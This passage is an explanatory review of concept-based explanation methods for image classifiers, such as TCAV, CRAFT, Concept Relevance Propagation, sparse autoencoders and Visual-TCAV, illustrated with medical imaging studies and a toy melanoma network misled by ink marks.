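Kim and colleagues also tested TCAV on networks whose behaviour they could check. They trained four networks to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers in photographs with a word written at the bottom. For one network the word always matched the picture, and for the others they replaced some or all of the words at random. They then measured each network's accuracy on photographs without words, where a network that relied on the words would do badly.

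By this measure, all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption to recognise cabs. For cucumbers, the balance depended on how reliable the captions had been in training. The TCAV scores closely followed both patterns.

The researchers then showed heatmaps from two of the networks to 50 people recruited online, who rated how important the picture and the caption were to the model. They identified the more important one only 52% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. Participants were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

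The comparison is somewhat unfair to heatmaps, because the participants never had to interpret a TCAV score and the researchers had already chosen the two concepts to compare. But the photographs favoured heatmaps, because the caption was always at the bottom, apart from the object, and a viewer only had to judge which region was more important. Heatmaps would presumably do worse on a skin lesion, where the features overlap.

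The same paper reports the first medical use of TCAV, on a network that grades diabetic retinopathy from 0 to 4. For the most advanced grade, the relevant clinical signs had high scores and an irrelevant one had a low score. For mild disease (grade 1), a type of aneurysm more typical of moderate disease (grade 2) also scored fairly high. This fits the network's frequent error of grading mild cases as moderate. The doctor who reviewed the results said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less weight in mild cases.

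This illustrates how concepts let a doctor criticise a model in clinical terms, although it involved only one doctor and the researchers did not test whether following her advice would improve the grading. Agreement with clinical practice can also be hard to judge. The signs that Kim and colleagues list include scars from laser treatment, which indicate serious disease but are also traces of earlier treatment, like the chest drains that misled the collapsed-lung classifiers. A TCAV score can show that a network is sensitive to these scars, but it can't show whether the network should rely on them.

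### Concepts in skin lesions

Lucieri and colleagues ran a larger medical test on a network from a team that had done well in a 2017 skin lesion competition. The network sorts photographs into melanoma, ordinary moles (naevi) and seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth. They took the concepts from two public collections labelled by dermatologists, using 823 photographs from derm7pt and all 200 from PH². They trained 20 vectors per concept and compared their TCAV scores with those of 50 vectors trained on randomly labelled images.

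The results for the derm7pt concepts matched the textbooks. An atypical pigment network (an uneven grid of brown lines), irregular streaks and a blue-whitish veil all pushed predictions towards melanoma and away from naevi. A typical pigment network and regular dots did the opposite. The PH² concepts were weaker, probably because there were so few examples. Only 36 of the PH² photographs had a blue-whitish veil, and 25 had regression structures (scar-like or grey-blue areas). Many of the linear classifiers were barely better than chance, and the researchers dropped every concept whose classifier was less than 55% accurate.

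The researchers conclude that the network uses disease-related concepts correctly, but their result could also come from a correlation between the concepts and the diagnosis. Their concept examples were whole photographs of melanomas and naevi, and the signs they tested are used in diagnosis because they are more common in one than in the other. If most of the photographs with a veil are melanomas, a vector that separates "veil" from "no veil" will also partly separate melanoma from naevus. That vector could then raise the melanoma score even if the network ignored veils.

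The scores for seborrheic keratosis are consistent with this worry. They resembled the melanoma scores even though the growth is harmless, as one might expect if the vectors pointed partly "away from naevus". Lucieri and colleagues suggest instead that these growths contain similar structures, and they cite a clinical study that found some. Balancing the diagnoses within each set of concept examples would help distinguish the two explanations.

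### From presence to measurement

Many clinical findings are matters of degree. A nucleus isn't simply large or small, and pathologists give higher grades to tumours with larger nuclei. Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018), in *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, therefore replaced the yes-or-no classifier in TCAV with a regression. They measure the concept in each example image, then find the vector *v* that best predicts the measurement from the activations:

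measurement = v · f(x) + error

The vector points towards increasing values of the measurement, such as nucleus size. The derivative of the network's output along this vector shows how the output would respond to such an increase.

The researchers tried this on a network that is about 92% accurate at distinguishing tumour from normal tissue in lymph node samples from breast cancer patients. The concept examples were 300 patches of breast tissue in which annotators had outlined the nuclei. They used the outlines to compute the size and shape of the nuclei and several measures of their texture.

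They also proposed a score called Br, for bidirectional relevance:

Br = R² × (mean of the derivatives / standard deviation of the derivatives)

R² is the share of the variation in the measurement that the regression explains, so a poorly fitted concept gets a low score. The researchers then divide every score by the largest absolute value among the concepts, which puts them between −1 and 1. A negative score means that more of the concept makes "tumour" less likely. The 2020 follow-up by Graziani and colleagues gives these results:

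| Property of the nuclei | TCAV | Br |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Contrast (differences between neighbouring pixels) | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Angular second moment (uniformity of texture) | 0.05 | −0.53 |
| Correlation (how well a pixel predicts its neighbours) | 0.01 | −1 |

The importance of contrast makes clinical sense, because unusually dark nuclei are a recognised sign of abnormality. For area, only 34% of the derivatives were positive, so TCAV suggests that larger nuclei make a tumour prediction less likely, yet Br is slightly positive. A minority of patches probably had large positive derivatives that outweighed many small negative ones. Counting only the signs ignores these differences in size, so it can reverse the apparent direction of an effect.

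Significance testing with Br also ruled out the Euler number, a measure of shape, which had passed with TCAV scores. The regression for this concept was so unstable that its vectors may have been random directions.

However, Br is better understood as a measure of how consistent an effect is, combined with how well the network represents the concept. It doesn't measure the size of the effect either, although the follow-up says it adds information about magnitude. Doubling every derivative doubles both the mean and the standard deviation, so their ratio stays the same. Suppose the toy network were slightly non-linear, with derivatives of 1.8 and 2.2 for pigment and 0.9 and 1.1 for ink on two photographs. With equal R², pigment and ink would get the same Br. In the original toy network, the derivatives don't vary at all, so Br would be infinite, a problem the follow-up acknowledges.

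The follow-up improved the fit by pooling each feature map, or replacing it with its maximum or average, before running the regression. For nucleus area in the deepest layer tested, taking the maximum raised R² from 0.46 to 0.60. The researchers also applied the method to retinopathy of prematurity, an eye disease of premature babies, using measurements of how wide, curved and twisted the blood vessels were. The regressions explained up to 80% of the variation in that test.

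### What has happened since, and what concepts cost

Researchers still use concept vectors in medicine, but not often. *A severity-aware multi-task CNN-transformer framework for explainable diabetic foot ulcer triage* reports TCAV results alongside Grad-CAM maps. Visible bone or tendon and dead tissue had the strongest links to predictions of high severity. The paper describes these links as associations, not as proof that the model reasons like a clinician. *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors* (2025) uses the vectors to alter chest X-rays. Its method encodes an X-ray with a network trained to compress and reconstruct images, moves the code along the vector for a concept such as an enlarged heart, and decodes the result. The difference between the decoded images shows how that network represents the concept visually, which a TCAV score alone can't show.

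The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Attribution methods appeared in 37 of them and concept-based methods in six, three of which used TCAV. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* suggests that concept-based methods are rare in medical imaging because users have to supply sets of examples.

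Collecting examples takes little work for everyday concepts. Kim and colleagues downloaded 30 pictures per concept from a search engine and found that "arms" mattered more than the other concepts they tested for the label "dumbbell". Medical examples need an expert to label them, and experts disagree. Lucieri and colleagues say that agreeing on one standard for skin lesions would take dermatologists an enormous amount of time. Regression vectors also need measurements, which for nuclei means outlining each one by hand or with software. According to Innani and colleagues, concept labels take work to curate, but clinicians can check the resulting explanations directly.

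Unlike LIME, TCAV also needs access to the network's activations and gradients.

A harder problem is that TCAV can only test concepts that someone has thought of. Graziani and colleagues accept that nobody can test every possible concept, and recommend starting with general ones like texture and adding more when experts request them. Methods that discover concepts automatically are meant to remove this limit. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) bring these methods into a single framework in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*.

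If the toy network's developers had never suspected ink, they would have tested pigment, got a score of 1.0 and been reassured. The heatmap would at least have highlighted the stray mark in the bottom-right corner, where there was no mole.

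## Joining them with concepts discovered inside the model

Neither the heatmap nor TCAV showed how much of the toy network's melanoma score came from ink. Achtibat and colleagues argue that each kind of method gives only "partial insights" and leaves the user to work out the rest. Fel and colleagues, who developed CRAFT, criticize attribution maps for the same reason.

Both teams think that a trained network already contains the information a heatmap leaves out. Each value in a feature map has a position and a channel. A heatmap keeps the positions but adds the channels together, while an explanation can keep both without needing concept labels. The researchers look for patterns in the network's activations first and interpret them afterwards.

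### Concepts as factors of the activations

The methods for discovering concepts look quite different from one another. In the framework paper that followed CRAFT, Fel and colleagues showed that they all solve versions of one problem, known as dictionary learning. Put the activations into a table A, with one row per image or image patch and one column per channel. Then look for two smaller tables whose product is close to A:

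A ≈ UVᵀ

Each column of the dictionary V is a concept vector like TCAV's, but it is learned from the data instead of from examples that someone chose. U holds the coefficients, which measure how much of each concept is in each image. The fit minimises the squared error ‖A − UVᵀ‖², and the methods differ in the constraints they place on U and V.

ACE (Ghorbani et al., 2019) cuts the images of one class into segments, fills the area around each segment with a constant value and runs the results through the network. It then groups the activations with K-means clustering. Each segment belongs to only one cluster, so each row of U has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Principal component analysis (PCA) instead requires the concept vectors to be at right angles to each other and picks the directions in which the activations vary most. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which ICE and CRAFT use,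 allows no negative numbers in either table, so a concept can add to an activation but can't cancel out another concept.

In the toy photograph, the four quarters have (pigment, ink) activations of (4, 4), (0, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 4). K-means with three clusters finds "pigment with ink", "ink alone" and "neither". These clusters reproduce the table exactly, but they make the inked mole a single concept, so its credit can't be divided between pigment and ink. NMF can represent (4, 4) as 4 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), which is pigment plus ink.

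NMF can also represent it as 4 × (1, 1) and keep (0, 1) as a second concept for ink alone. This fits just as well and contains no negative numbers. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that CRAFT's solutions may not be unique, although their results varied little between runs. Adding an image of a mole without ink, with activations of (4, 0), rules out the second dictionary, because no non-negative mixture of (1, 1) and (0, 1) produces it. The method is therefore guaranteed to separate two features only if some images show them apart. This limits its ability to find shortcuts, which are useful to a classifier because they tend to accompany the disease.

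Fel and colleagues compared the three factorisations on ten classes of everyday photographs, with 16,000 images per class. Hossain, Amirli and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Heatmaps*, repeated the comparison on HAM10000, a collection of skin-lesion photographs. These are the results for ResNet-50:

| Method | Error, everyday | Error, skin | Zero coefficients, everyday | Zero coefficients, skin | Instability, everyday | Instability, skin |
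|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0% | 0% | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| K-means | 0.66 | 0.37 | 95% | 96% | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 0.28 | 44% | 35% | 0.14 | 0.07 |

The error is the relative difference between the activations and their reconstruction. Zero coefficients are desirable because they mean an image contains only a few concepts. To measure instability, the researchers refitted each method on different subsets of the images, paired the most similar concept vectors and calculated the distance between the vectors in each pair.

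PCA has the lowest error, as theory guarantees for a fixed number of concepts. But its vectors change a lot from one subset to another, and every image contains some of every concept. It can also miss a concept that hardly varies. Fel and colleagues give the example of a dog's head, which PCA might miss if it appears in every picture of a dog. PCA could also miss irregular pigment in a set of melanomas. K-means is the most stable but can't represent an image that combines concepts.

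NMF isn't the best method on any of these measures. Both teams chose it as a compromise, and the skin-lesion results suggest that this compromise also works for medical images. But all three methods lose information. An error of 0.57 on everyday photographs is large, and an explanation based on the reconstruction can't cover what the reconstruction leaves out.

### Scoring concepts instead of pixels

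A concept may help to reconstruct the activations without affecting the prediction. Grass, for example, might be common in pictures of St Bernards and prominent in the activations, yet have little effect on whether the model recognises the breed. The second half of Fel and colleagues' framework therefore measures each concept's importance to the prediction by applying attribution methods to concepts instead of pixels.

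If *g* stands for the layers after the factorisation and *u* for one image's coefficients, the reconstructed score is

y = g(uVᵀ)

Any attribution method can now take the entries of *u* as its inputs. We can hide a concept by setting its coefficient to zero, or apply Integrated Gradients, starting from a baseline with no concepts and ending at the actual image. The plain gradient with respect to a coefficient is TCAV's directional derivative, which ACE and ICE both use to rank concepts. Fel and colleagues derived seven more importance measures this way.

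The calculation is simplest at the end of the network, where the logit is a weighted sum. If *w* holds the class weights and *b* the bias, then

y = b + u₁(v₁ · w) + u₂(v₂ · w) + …

Each concept adds a fixed amount to the logit, and removing it lowers the logit by exactly that amount. Fel and colleagues prove that in this case several methods, including Integrated Gradients and hiding one concept at a time, rank the concepts in the order of removal that lowers the logit as fast as possible.

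The theorem takes the dictionary as given. In the toy network, a dictionary of pure pigment and pure ink gives the two concepts 2 points each. The alternative dictionary gives 3 points to "pigment with ink" and 1 to "ink alone", a split that only repeats the heatmap. Each ranking is optimal for its own dictionary, but only the first would show a developer how much the ink matters.

Scores for individual images can also be combined to describe a whole class. Fel and colleagues recorded the most important concept in each image, then calculated how often each concept came first and how accurate the classifier was when it did. For one network, peel texture came first in about 90% of lemon pictures. When a pile of round, yellow objects came first, the network was right only 40% of the time. Fel and colleagues also used the scores to examine errors, such as a cathedral roof that the network labelled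 "lemon", apparently because of its wedge shape.

### How CRAFT finds and locates concepts

CRAFT explains one class at a time. It starts with the images that the network assigns to the class, whatever their true labels, because the aim is to explain the model. It takes crops of these images, enlarges them to the network's input size, records their activations and averages each channel over the grid. Modern networks are often trained on crops, so crops should be closer to their training data than ACE's segments, which are surrounded by a constant fill. NMF then factorises the activations into 25 concepts. For the class "chain saw", these included the engine, the blade, the operator's head and jeans, and tree trunks.

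Some concepts are hard to interpret, possibly because the last layers of a classifier pull images of the same class together and blend distinct features. CRAFT uses recursion to split such a concept into sub-concepts. It selects the 10% of crops in which the concept is strongest, then factorises their activations at an earlier layer. When volunteers compared a concept with one of its sub-concepts, they judged that the sub-concept fitted a given crop better about three-quarters of the time. However, recursion relies on earlier layers, where importance scores were less faithful in Fel and colleagues' later experiments on ResNet-50.

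To rank the concepts, CRAFT uses Sobol indices, a tool from engineering for finding out which inputs drive a system's output. It multiplies each coefficient by a random number between 0 and 1, passes the altered activations through the rest of the network and repeats this many times. The index for concept *i* is the share of the variation in the output that involves that concept:

Sᵢ = E[ Var(Y, varying only multiplier i) ] / Var(Y)

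Here Y is the output, and E is the average over settings of the other multipliers. The index includes a concept's effect even if the concept matters only in combination with another. CRAFT uses this index instead of TCAV's derivatives because gradients in large networks are noisy.

In the toy photograph, the output is 2m₁ + 2m₂, where m₁ and m₂ are the multipliers for pigment and ink. Each accounts for half of the output's variance, so both Sobol indices are 0.5. But a Sobol index isn't generally a share of the logit. If the contributions were 3 and 1, the indices would be 0.9 and 0.1, because variance scales with the square of the contribution. The index also has no sign, so a concept that lowered the melanoma score by 2 would get the same value as one that raised it by 2.

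The last step is to locate each concept, since averaging the feature maps discarded the positions. We would like to know how a concept's coefficient depends on each pixel. Ordinary backpropagation can't answer this directly, because the coefficients are the solution to an optimisation problem, not the output of a formula. CRAFT uses implicit differentiation. At the solution, certain equations must hold between the coefficients and the activations. Write them as F(U, A) = 0. If the activations change slightly, the coefficients must change in a way that keeps the equations true, which gives

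∂U/∂A = −(∂F/∂U)⁻¹ × ∂F/∂A

(The full version also includes the dictionary and some auxiliary variables.) Combining this with the network's gradients links the coefficient to the pixels. Grad-CAM, or almost any other attribution method, can then produce a concept map by explaining the concept's coefficient instead of the class score.

A concept map shows where the network detected a concept, not how much the concept contributed there. In the toy network, the map for ink would be equally bright at top-left and bottom-right even if the melanoma weight for ink were zero. To judge that contribution, the reader has to combine the map with the importance score, but CRAFT's Sobol score describes the class as a whole, not the individual image.

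*FACE* (2025) raises a different objection, that CRAFT fits its factorisation only to the activations, so the classifier's predictions from the reconstruction may differ from its original ones. *FACE* penalises this difference by adding the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, to its objective. This should favour concepts that the classifier uses over ones that only help reconstruct the activations.

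### Concept Relevance Propagation

Concept Relevance Propagation, or CRP, skips the factorisation. Achtibat and colleagues take the network's own channels as the concepts and ask how much of the score passed through each one. Their starting point is LRP, which hands the class score back through the network layer by layer. CRP adds a filter at one layer:

relevance passed from unit k to unit i = δₖ × Rₖ × (aᵢwᵢₖ) / (sum of aₕwₕₖ over all inputs h)

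This is the LRP formula with one new factor, δₖ, which is 1 if unit *k* is in a chosen channel and 0 otherwise. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the image through the network and start with the logit of the class.
2. Pass relevance back as usual until it reaches the chosen layer.
3. Set the relevance of every other channel in that layer to zero.
4. Pass what remains back to the pixels. This gives the channel's own map, and the sum of the map is its score.

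In the toy network, CRP keeps apart the pigment and ink relevance that LRP added together in its last step:

| Concept | Top-left | Top-right | Bottom-left | Bottom-right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular pigment | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Ink mark | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Both (the ordinary map) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Ink therefore supplied half of the evidence for melanoma. The heatmap contained only the bottom row, and TCAV gave both concepts a score of 1.0. CRP also shows that ink supplied a third of the score in the quarter with the mole, where the heatmap would have looked normal to a doctor.

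In one of Achtibat and colleagues' examples from a real network, the LRP map for a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, mostly highlights the head. CRP divides the score among channels that the researchers interpret as "dots", "red spot", "black eyes" and a striped pattern. The dots on the body are the most important concept in the prediction. By adding up relevance within each region, the researchers also found that the network had used a stripe of red in the tail.

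CRP can also trace a concept to simpler ones. In a picture of a bee-eater, a colourful bird, relevance passed from a channel for "animal on branch" to earlier channels for horizontal wood and colourful feathers. CRAFT's recursion has a similar purpose but needs many crops and a new factorisation, whereas CRP can trace concepts in a single image. According to the researchers, a CRP explanation takes about as long as a backward pass.

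CRP depends on the same choice of rules as LRP, so different rules can give a channel different scores. The toy example avoids this problem only because the network's last step is linear.

### Choosing pictures that show what a channel is for

A score of 2 for channel 274 means little to a doctor. Researchers usually interpret a channel by looking at the images that activate it most, but a channel can be highly active without helping the prediction. Achtibat and colleagues examined a group of VGG-16 channels that all respond to buttons and would look much the same judged by activation alone. In a picture of a remote control, the channels for round buttons counted in favour of "remote control", while one for keyboard layouts counted against it. For a laptop, the pattern was almost reversed.

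Their alternative is called Relevance Maximization. For each image in a collection, it adds up the channel's relevance to a chosen class, and it displays the images with the highest totals:

Activation Maximization: choose the images with the largest sum of zᵢ(x)

Relevance Maximization: choose the images with the largest sum of Rᵢ(x)

Here zᵢ is the channel's activation at position *i*, and Rᵢ is its relevance there. CRP can also crop each picture to the part that mattered, so the user sees an eye instead of a whole bird. The same channel can have different reference images for different classes if the network uses it differently for each.

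For the toy network, the two methods choose the same pictures because more ink always means more relevance. The relevance of ink is its average activation times the fixed weight of 1. In earlier layers, a channel's effect depends on what later layers do with it, so a channel may respond strongly to an image but have little relevance. Relevance Maximization is therefore most useful in the middle of the network.

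Channels are still imperfect units of explanation, because one channel may respond to several things and several channels may share one concept. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, note that directions which combine channels may suffer less from both problems. This favours factorising first, as CRAFT does, and CRP's relevance tracking can also be applied to the resulting concepts.

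### Sparse autoencoders

The newest way to find such directions is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to reproduce the activations of a larger one. It expands each activation vector *x* into a much longer list of numbers *z*, then reconstructs the original:

z = ReLU(W₁x + b)

x̂ = W₂z

Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of *z*). The second term drives most entries of *z* to zero for any given input, though some versions instead fix the number of non-zero entries. In the notation of the factorisation, *z* is a row of U and the columns of W₂ are the concept vectors. Unlike the factorisation, this method uses a network to compute the coefficients, which makes it practical to learn thousands of concepts from very large collections.

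*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse autoencoders with older factorisation methods on four large vision models. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations more accurately at the same level of sparsity, but they were less stable. When the researchers retrained the same autoencoder from different random starting points and matched up the resulting concepts, the average similarity for one common type of autoencoder was only about 0.5, where 1 means identical. They say that, as a first approximation, half the concepts reappear when the autoencoder is retrained.

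Concepts that change each time the software is rerun would be hard to use in a hospital audit. The proposed remedy requires each concept vector to be a weighted average of real activations, which prevents the autoencoder from placing concepts where there are no data. This made the concepts about as stable as those from the older methods. A slightly relaxed version also matched ordinary autoencoders on reconstruction.

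Medical researchers have begun to use the technique. In *Mammo-SAE*, Nakka (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on a mammography model, expanding its 2,048 channels into 16,384 candidate concepts, and ranked the concepts by their average activation in images with a given finding. In several cases, keeping only the top ten or so recovered nearly all of the model's accuracy at detecting suspicious calcifications or masses. Removing more than ten made the accuracy fall sharply.

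The evidence that these concepts match clinical findings is less clear. In Nakka's example images, seven of the top ten concepts for calcification were active inside the area that annotators had marked, while the concepts for masses aligned poorly. Across the dataset, however, alignment was weak for both and slightly better for masses. Nakka drew boxes around the most active areas and scored how well they matched the marked areas, with 1 being a perfect match. The ten concepts averaged about 0.11 for calcification and 0.17 for masses.

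Nakka also found a concept that responded to the background and was active whether or not there was calcification. He takes this as evidence that the model partly relies on irrelevant features. Activity alone can't establish that, as the button channels show. Also, a concept that is equally active with and without calcification does little to distinguish the two cases. A relevance score for that concept would be better evidence.

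*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (Wesp, Holland and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, on 909,873 CT and MRI images. Ten concepts recovered 87.8% of a biomedical model's AUC at identifying anatomy, but guessing already scores 0.5 on that measure. The full model scored 0.907 and the ten concepts about 0.80, so they kept roughly 73% of its improvement over guessing. That is still a large share, given that ten numbers replaced 1,536.

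In pathology, *SCALE* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to turn 1,536 features of tissue images into 12,288 candidate concepts. *CLEAR-HPV* (2026) returns to K-means for slides of tumours linked to human papillomavirus. It gives more weight to the tissue patches that the slide classifier relied on, so the clusters reflect what mattered to the diagnosis and not just what was common on the slide.

### Building a classifier from discovered concepts

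The methods above explain an existing classifier. Hossain and colleagues use discovered concepts to build a new one, which they call a graph-based concept bottleneck model. It divides the image into overlapping patches, runs each patch through a trained network up to the last convolutional layer, and uses NMF to express the resulting features in terms of 6 to 16 concepts. Each concept becomes a graph node that combines the features of the patches containing that concept. A graph attention network then learns how the concepts should influence one another and predicts the diagnosis.

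The model's output shows which concepts were present, which patches contained them and how sensitive the prediction was to each one. In one melanoma photograph, it highlighted a pigment pattern, the boundary of the lesion and its dark centre. Unlike a simple weighted sum, the graph can represent combinations, such as a pigment pattern that is suspicious only near an irregular border.

The graph model was more accurate than the original network on all four datasets when it started from ResNet-50. On HAM10000, the AUC rose from 0.891 to 0.923. On PH², it rose from 0.903 to 0.960, and the model used an average of only two concepts out of ten, but the test set contained only about 30 of the 200 photographs. But with MobileNet-V2, the graph model did worse than the plain network on every dataset, including a drop from 0.901 to 0.830 on derm7pt.

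These results suggest that discovered concepts can support an accurate classifier, but not that adding them reliably improves one.

### Someone still has to name the concepts

CRAFT, CRP and sparse autoencoders all produce numbered concepts, each with some pictures. A person then has to decide what the pictures have in common. Fel and colleagues warn that some of CRAFT's concepts are hard to label and that this invites confirmation bias. For example, a dermatologist who expects a melanoma classifier to use pigment might look at pictures of moles marked with ink and label the concept "irregular pigment".

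Sometimes there is no single correct name. Achtibat and colleagues found one channel that responds to watermarks, a puma's whiskers and spider webs. "Thin pale lines" might cover all three, but it would hide that only the watermark is a shortcut. Factorisation doesn't necessarily solve this. Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026) show in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* that one of *FACE*'s concepts for "electric guitar" highlights different regions in different pictures.

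Software can suggest names for channels. Dreyer and colleagues collect the images that activate a channel most, crop them using CRP and convert them to vectors with a model such as CLIP, which represents images and text in the same space. They average the vectors and choose the closest label from a list, or none if nothing is close enough. This makes it possible to label a whole network, but averaging could fail for a channel with several meanings, because the average of the vectors for whiskers and watermarks, for example, may not be close to the label for either.

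Wesp and colleagues asked a medical language model to describe 100 concepts from each of two vision models. A second copy of the language model then had to pick the right description out of five. It succeeded for 83 concepts from one vision model and 70 from the other, compared with 20 expected by chance. However, the researchers had selected the 100 most coherent concepts, and the wrong options were descriptions of other, randomly chosen concepts, which may have been easy to reject. No clinician checked the descriptions. The scans showed only normal anatomy, so the test provides little evidence about whether the method can describe signs of disease.

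Akash and colleagues instead choose the names first. A language model proposes 25 visual features for each class, and CLIP estimates how strongly each feature is present at each position. These estimates replace U in the factorisation, so the method learns only V, the directions in the classifier's activations that correspond to the names. For an eye disease, the result might be a map labelled "drusen-like structures" (yellow deposits under the retina).

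This keeps the names consistent across images, but as with TCAV, a feature that isn't on the list can't appear in the explanation. If the language model proposed "irregular pigment" and "uneven border" for melanoma but not "ink mark", the method would still try to reconstruct all the activations, so it could attribute some of the ink's contribution to a genuine clinical sign.

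## Joining them with concepts that already have names

A dermatologist who wants to know whether a classifier relies on a blue-whitish veil could search for it among CRAFT's numbered concepts, but it may not be among them. Starting with the veil is more direct. TCAV does this, but its scores don't show where a concept is in the image or how much it contributed. Several newer methods keep the named concept and add its location, its contribution, or both.

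### Finding where a named concept is

Lucieri, Bajwa and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining AI-based Decision Support Systems using Concept Localization Maps*, locate the concept within the image. As in TCAV, they train a linear classifier to detect the concept from the network's activations. They then slide a black square across the image and record how the concept score changes. The concept is located where covering the image lowers the score most. A second version keeps the tenth of the activations with the largest weights in the concept vector and uses gradients to calculate which pixels affect them.

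To test the maps, the researchers made 7,500 artificial images modelled on skin lesions. A large shape stands for the lesion, and smaller, semi-transparent shapes inside it, which can overlap, stand for clinical signs. An image's class depends on combinations of shapes, such as a hexagon with a star. On average, the sliding-square maps recovered 68% of a concept's true area, while two gradient versions recovered 38% and 36%. Even the better maps were imprecise, as the area shared by map and concept was at most 26% of the area they covered together.

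The maps were more useful for checking names. The researchers trained a network to classify faces by gender and fitted vectors for several kinds of facial hair. The "sideburns" vector never located sideburns, only beards in general, and the "goatee" and "moustache" vectors rarely distinguished the two. The network had probably learned a single concept of facial hair, since finer distinctions wouldn't help with its task. All these vectors detected their concepts with more than 80% accuracy, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. A vector named "irregular streaks" could likewise be responding to streaks of any kind.

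### Visual-TCAV: adding the amount

A concept localization map doesn't show whether the concept affected the prediction. Visual-TCAV, the method of De Santis and colleagues, produces both a map and a contribution:

1. Compute the difference-of-means concept vector and average it over positions. This leaves one number per channel, pᵢ, which measures how strongly channel *i* is associated with the concept.
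2. Use these numbers to weight the image's feature maps, Fᵢ, and add them up. This is the Grad-CAM recipe with the vector's entries as weights:

   concept map = ReLU(p₁F₁ + p₂F₂ + …)

3. Rescale the map to run from 0 to 1, where 0 is a typical value for the random images and 1 is a typical value for the concept's example images.
4. Apply Integrated Gradients to the feature maps instead of the pixels, with all zeros as the baseline. This gives every cell of every channel a share of the class logit.
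5. Weight those shares by the concept vector, multiply by the concept map and add up the result:

   concept attribution = sum over positions of [ M(x, y) × (p₁IG₁(x, y) + p₂IG₂(x, y) + …) ]

Here M is the rescaled map and IGᵢ is the attribution of channel *i*. In this last step, the method sets negative entries of the vector to zero and divides the rest by the largest entry.

The map is the same for every class because its weights come from the concept. The attribution depends on the class.

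In the toy network, the ink vector is (0, 1), so the map is the ink channel. It is bright at top-left and bottom-right, where we can rescale its values to 1. Integrated Gradients gives the pigment channel 2 at top-left and the ink channel 1 in each inked quarter. The ink vector's pigment component is 0, so ink's attribution is 1 + 1 = 2. Concept Relevance Propagation gave the same answer, but with that method someone had to work out afterwards that the channel represented ink.

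The full method also discards negative attributions and rescales the rest to total 1 for the highest-scoring class. Ink's 2 points out of 4 become 0.5. This makes scores easier to compare, but a concept that counted against melanoma would get zero, the same as an irrelevant one.

The attributions of different concepts don't necessarily add up to the logit. De Santis and colleagues warn against summing them because concepts can be related, as "car" and "wheel" are. An impure vector causes a similar problem. Suppose the example photographs of ink mostly showed suspicious moles, with mean activations of (2, 3) instead of (1, 3). Subtracting the random mean of (1, 1) gives (1, 2), or (0.5, 1) after dividing by the largest entry. If the map is still 1 in both inked quarters, the top-left now contributes (0.5 × 2) + (1 × 1) = 2 and the bottom-right contributes 1. Ink's attribution rises to 3 because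 it now includes half of pigment's contribution, and the map doesn't show this error.

With a good concept vector, the method can explain mistakes. In one example from De Santis and colleagues, a network labelled an ox "dalmatian", and the concept "spotted" accounted for more than half of the dalmatian logit. For a class-level score, they average the attributions over about 200 images. If a concept such as ink appears in only some images, they average over those images, so the score measures how much the concept matters when it is present, not how often it appears.

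They typically use 30 example images per concept. In a test with the concepts "striped" and "steeple", cutting the examples from 120 and 75, respectively, to 30 each changed the attribution by less than 0.01 on average. Clinical signs may need more examples, since they can be subtle and vary between patients.

### ConEx: concepts from a language model

Collecting even 30 examples per concept is laborious when there are hundreds of concepts. *ConEx*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, automates this step. The language model GPT-4o proposes visual features for each class, such as "floppy ears" and "friendly expression" for a golden retriever. GroundedSAM, a model that outlines whatever a phrase describes, then searches that class's images for each feature. The method keeps features that appear in at least 15% of the images and pass a 20% threshold for overlap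 with the object. This left 3,602 concepts for ImageNet.

The outlines also give cleaner concept vectors. The method computes the difference of means from 100 segments that show the concept and 100 that show other concepts, and masks out the rest of the image at every layer of the network. This should reduce the kind of contamination that inflated the ink score above. Vectors from segments scored 0.68 on how closely they match new examples of their concept, compared with 0.59 for vectors from whole images.

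To explain a prediction, *ConEx* makes a concept map much as Visual-TCAV does, but multiplies it by relevance from LRP instead of Integrated Gradients:

importance map = M × (p₁R₁ + p₂R₂ + …)

Rᵢ is the relevance of channel *i*, and negative entries of the vector again count as zero. A region is bright only if the network detected the concept there and the region supported the class. In the toy network, LRP and Integrated Gradients give the same values, so the importance map for ink again adds up to 2.

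The method then tests each concept by blanking out the region where its map is above average:

weight = (P − P without the region) / P

P is the predicted probability of the class. The final heatmap is the sum of the importance maps, each multiplied by its concept's weight.

This test has a weakness when concepts overlap. In the toy photograph, ink's region is the top-left and bottom-right quarters, and blanking both also removes the pigment. If we use logits for simplicity, the score falls from 4 to 0, so ink's weight is 1. Blanking pigment's region, the top-left quarter, lowers the score from 4 to 1, so pigment's weight is 0.75. Ink looks more important although each concept contributed 2 to the score. The weight has the same flaw as an ordinary heatmap, because hiding a region hides everything in it. The class-level scores avoid this problem because they average the importance maps without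 the weights.

People found the concepts fairly easy to recognise. In a study with 58 participants, each person saw a highlighted concept and chose the best match from five candidates. They were right 72% of the time with *ConEx* and 58% of the time with ACE, the clustering method.

In medical use, the filters could hide an artefact that the classifier relies on, which would make the explanation misleading. For example, an ink mark beside a mole would probably fail the overlap test even if GPT-4o listed ink as a feature of melanoma. The paper suggests that human-aligned concepts can keep background artefacts and dataset biases out of explanations.

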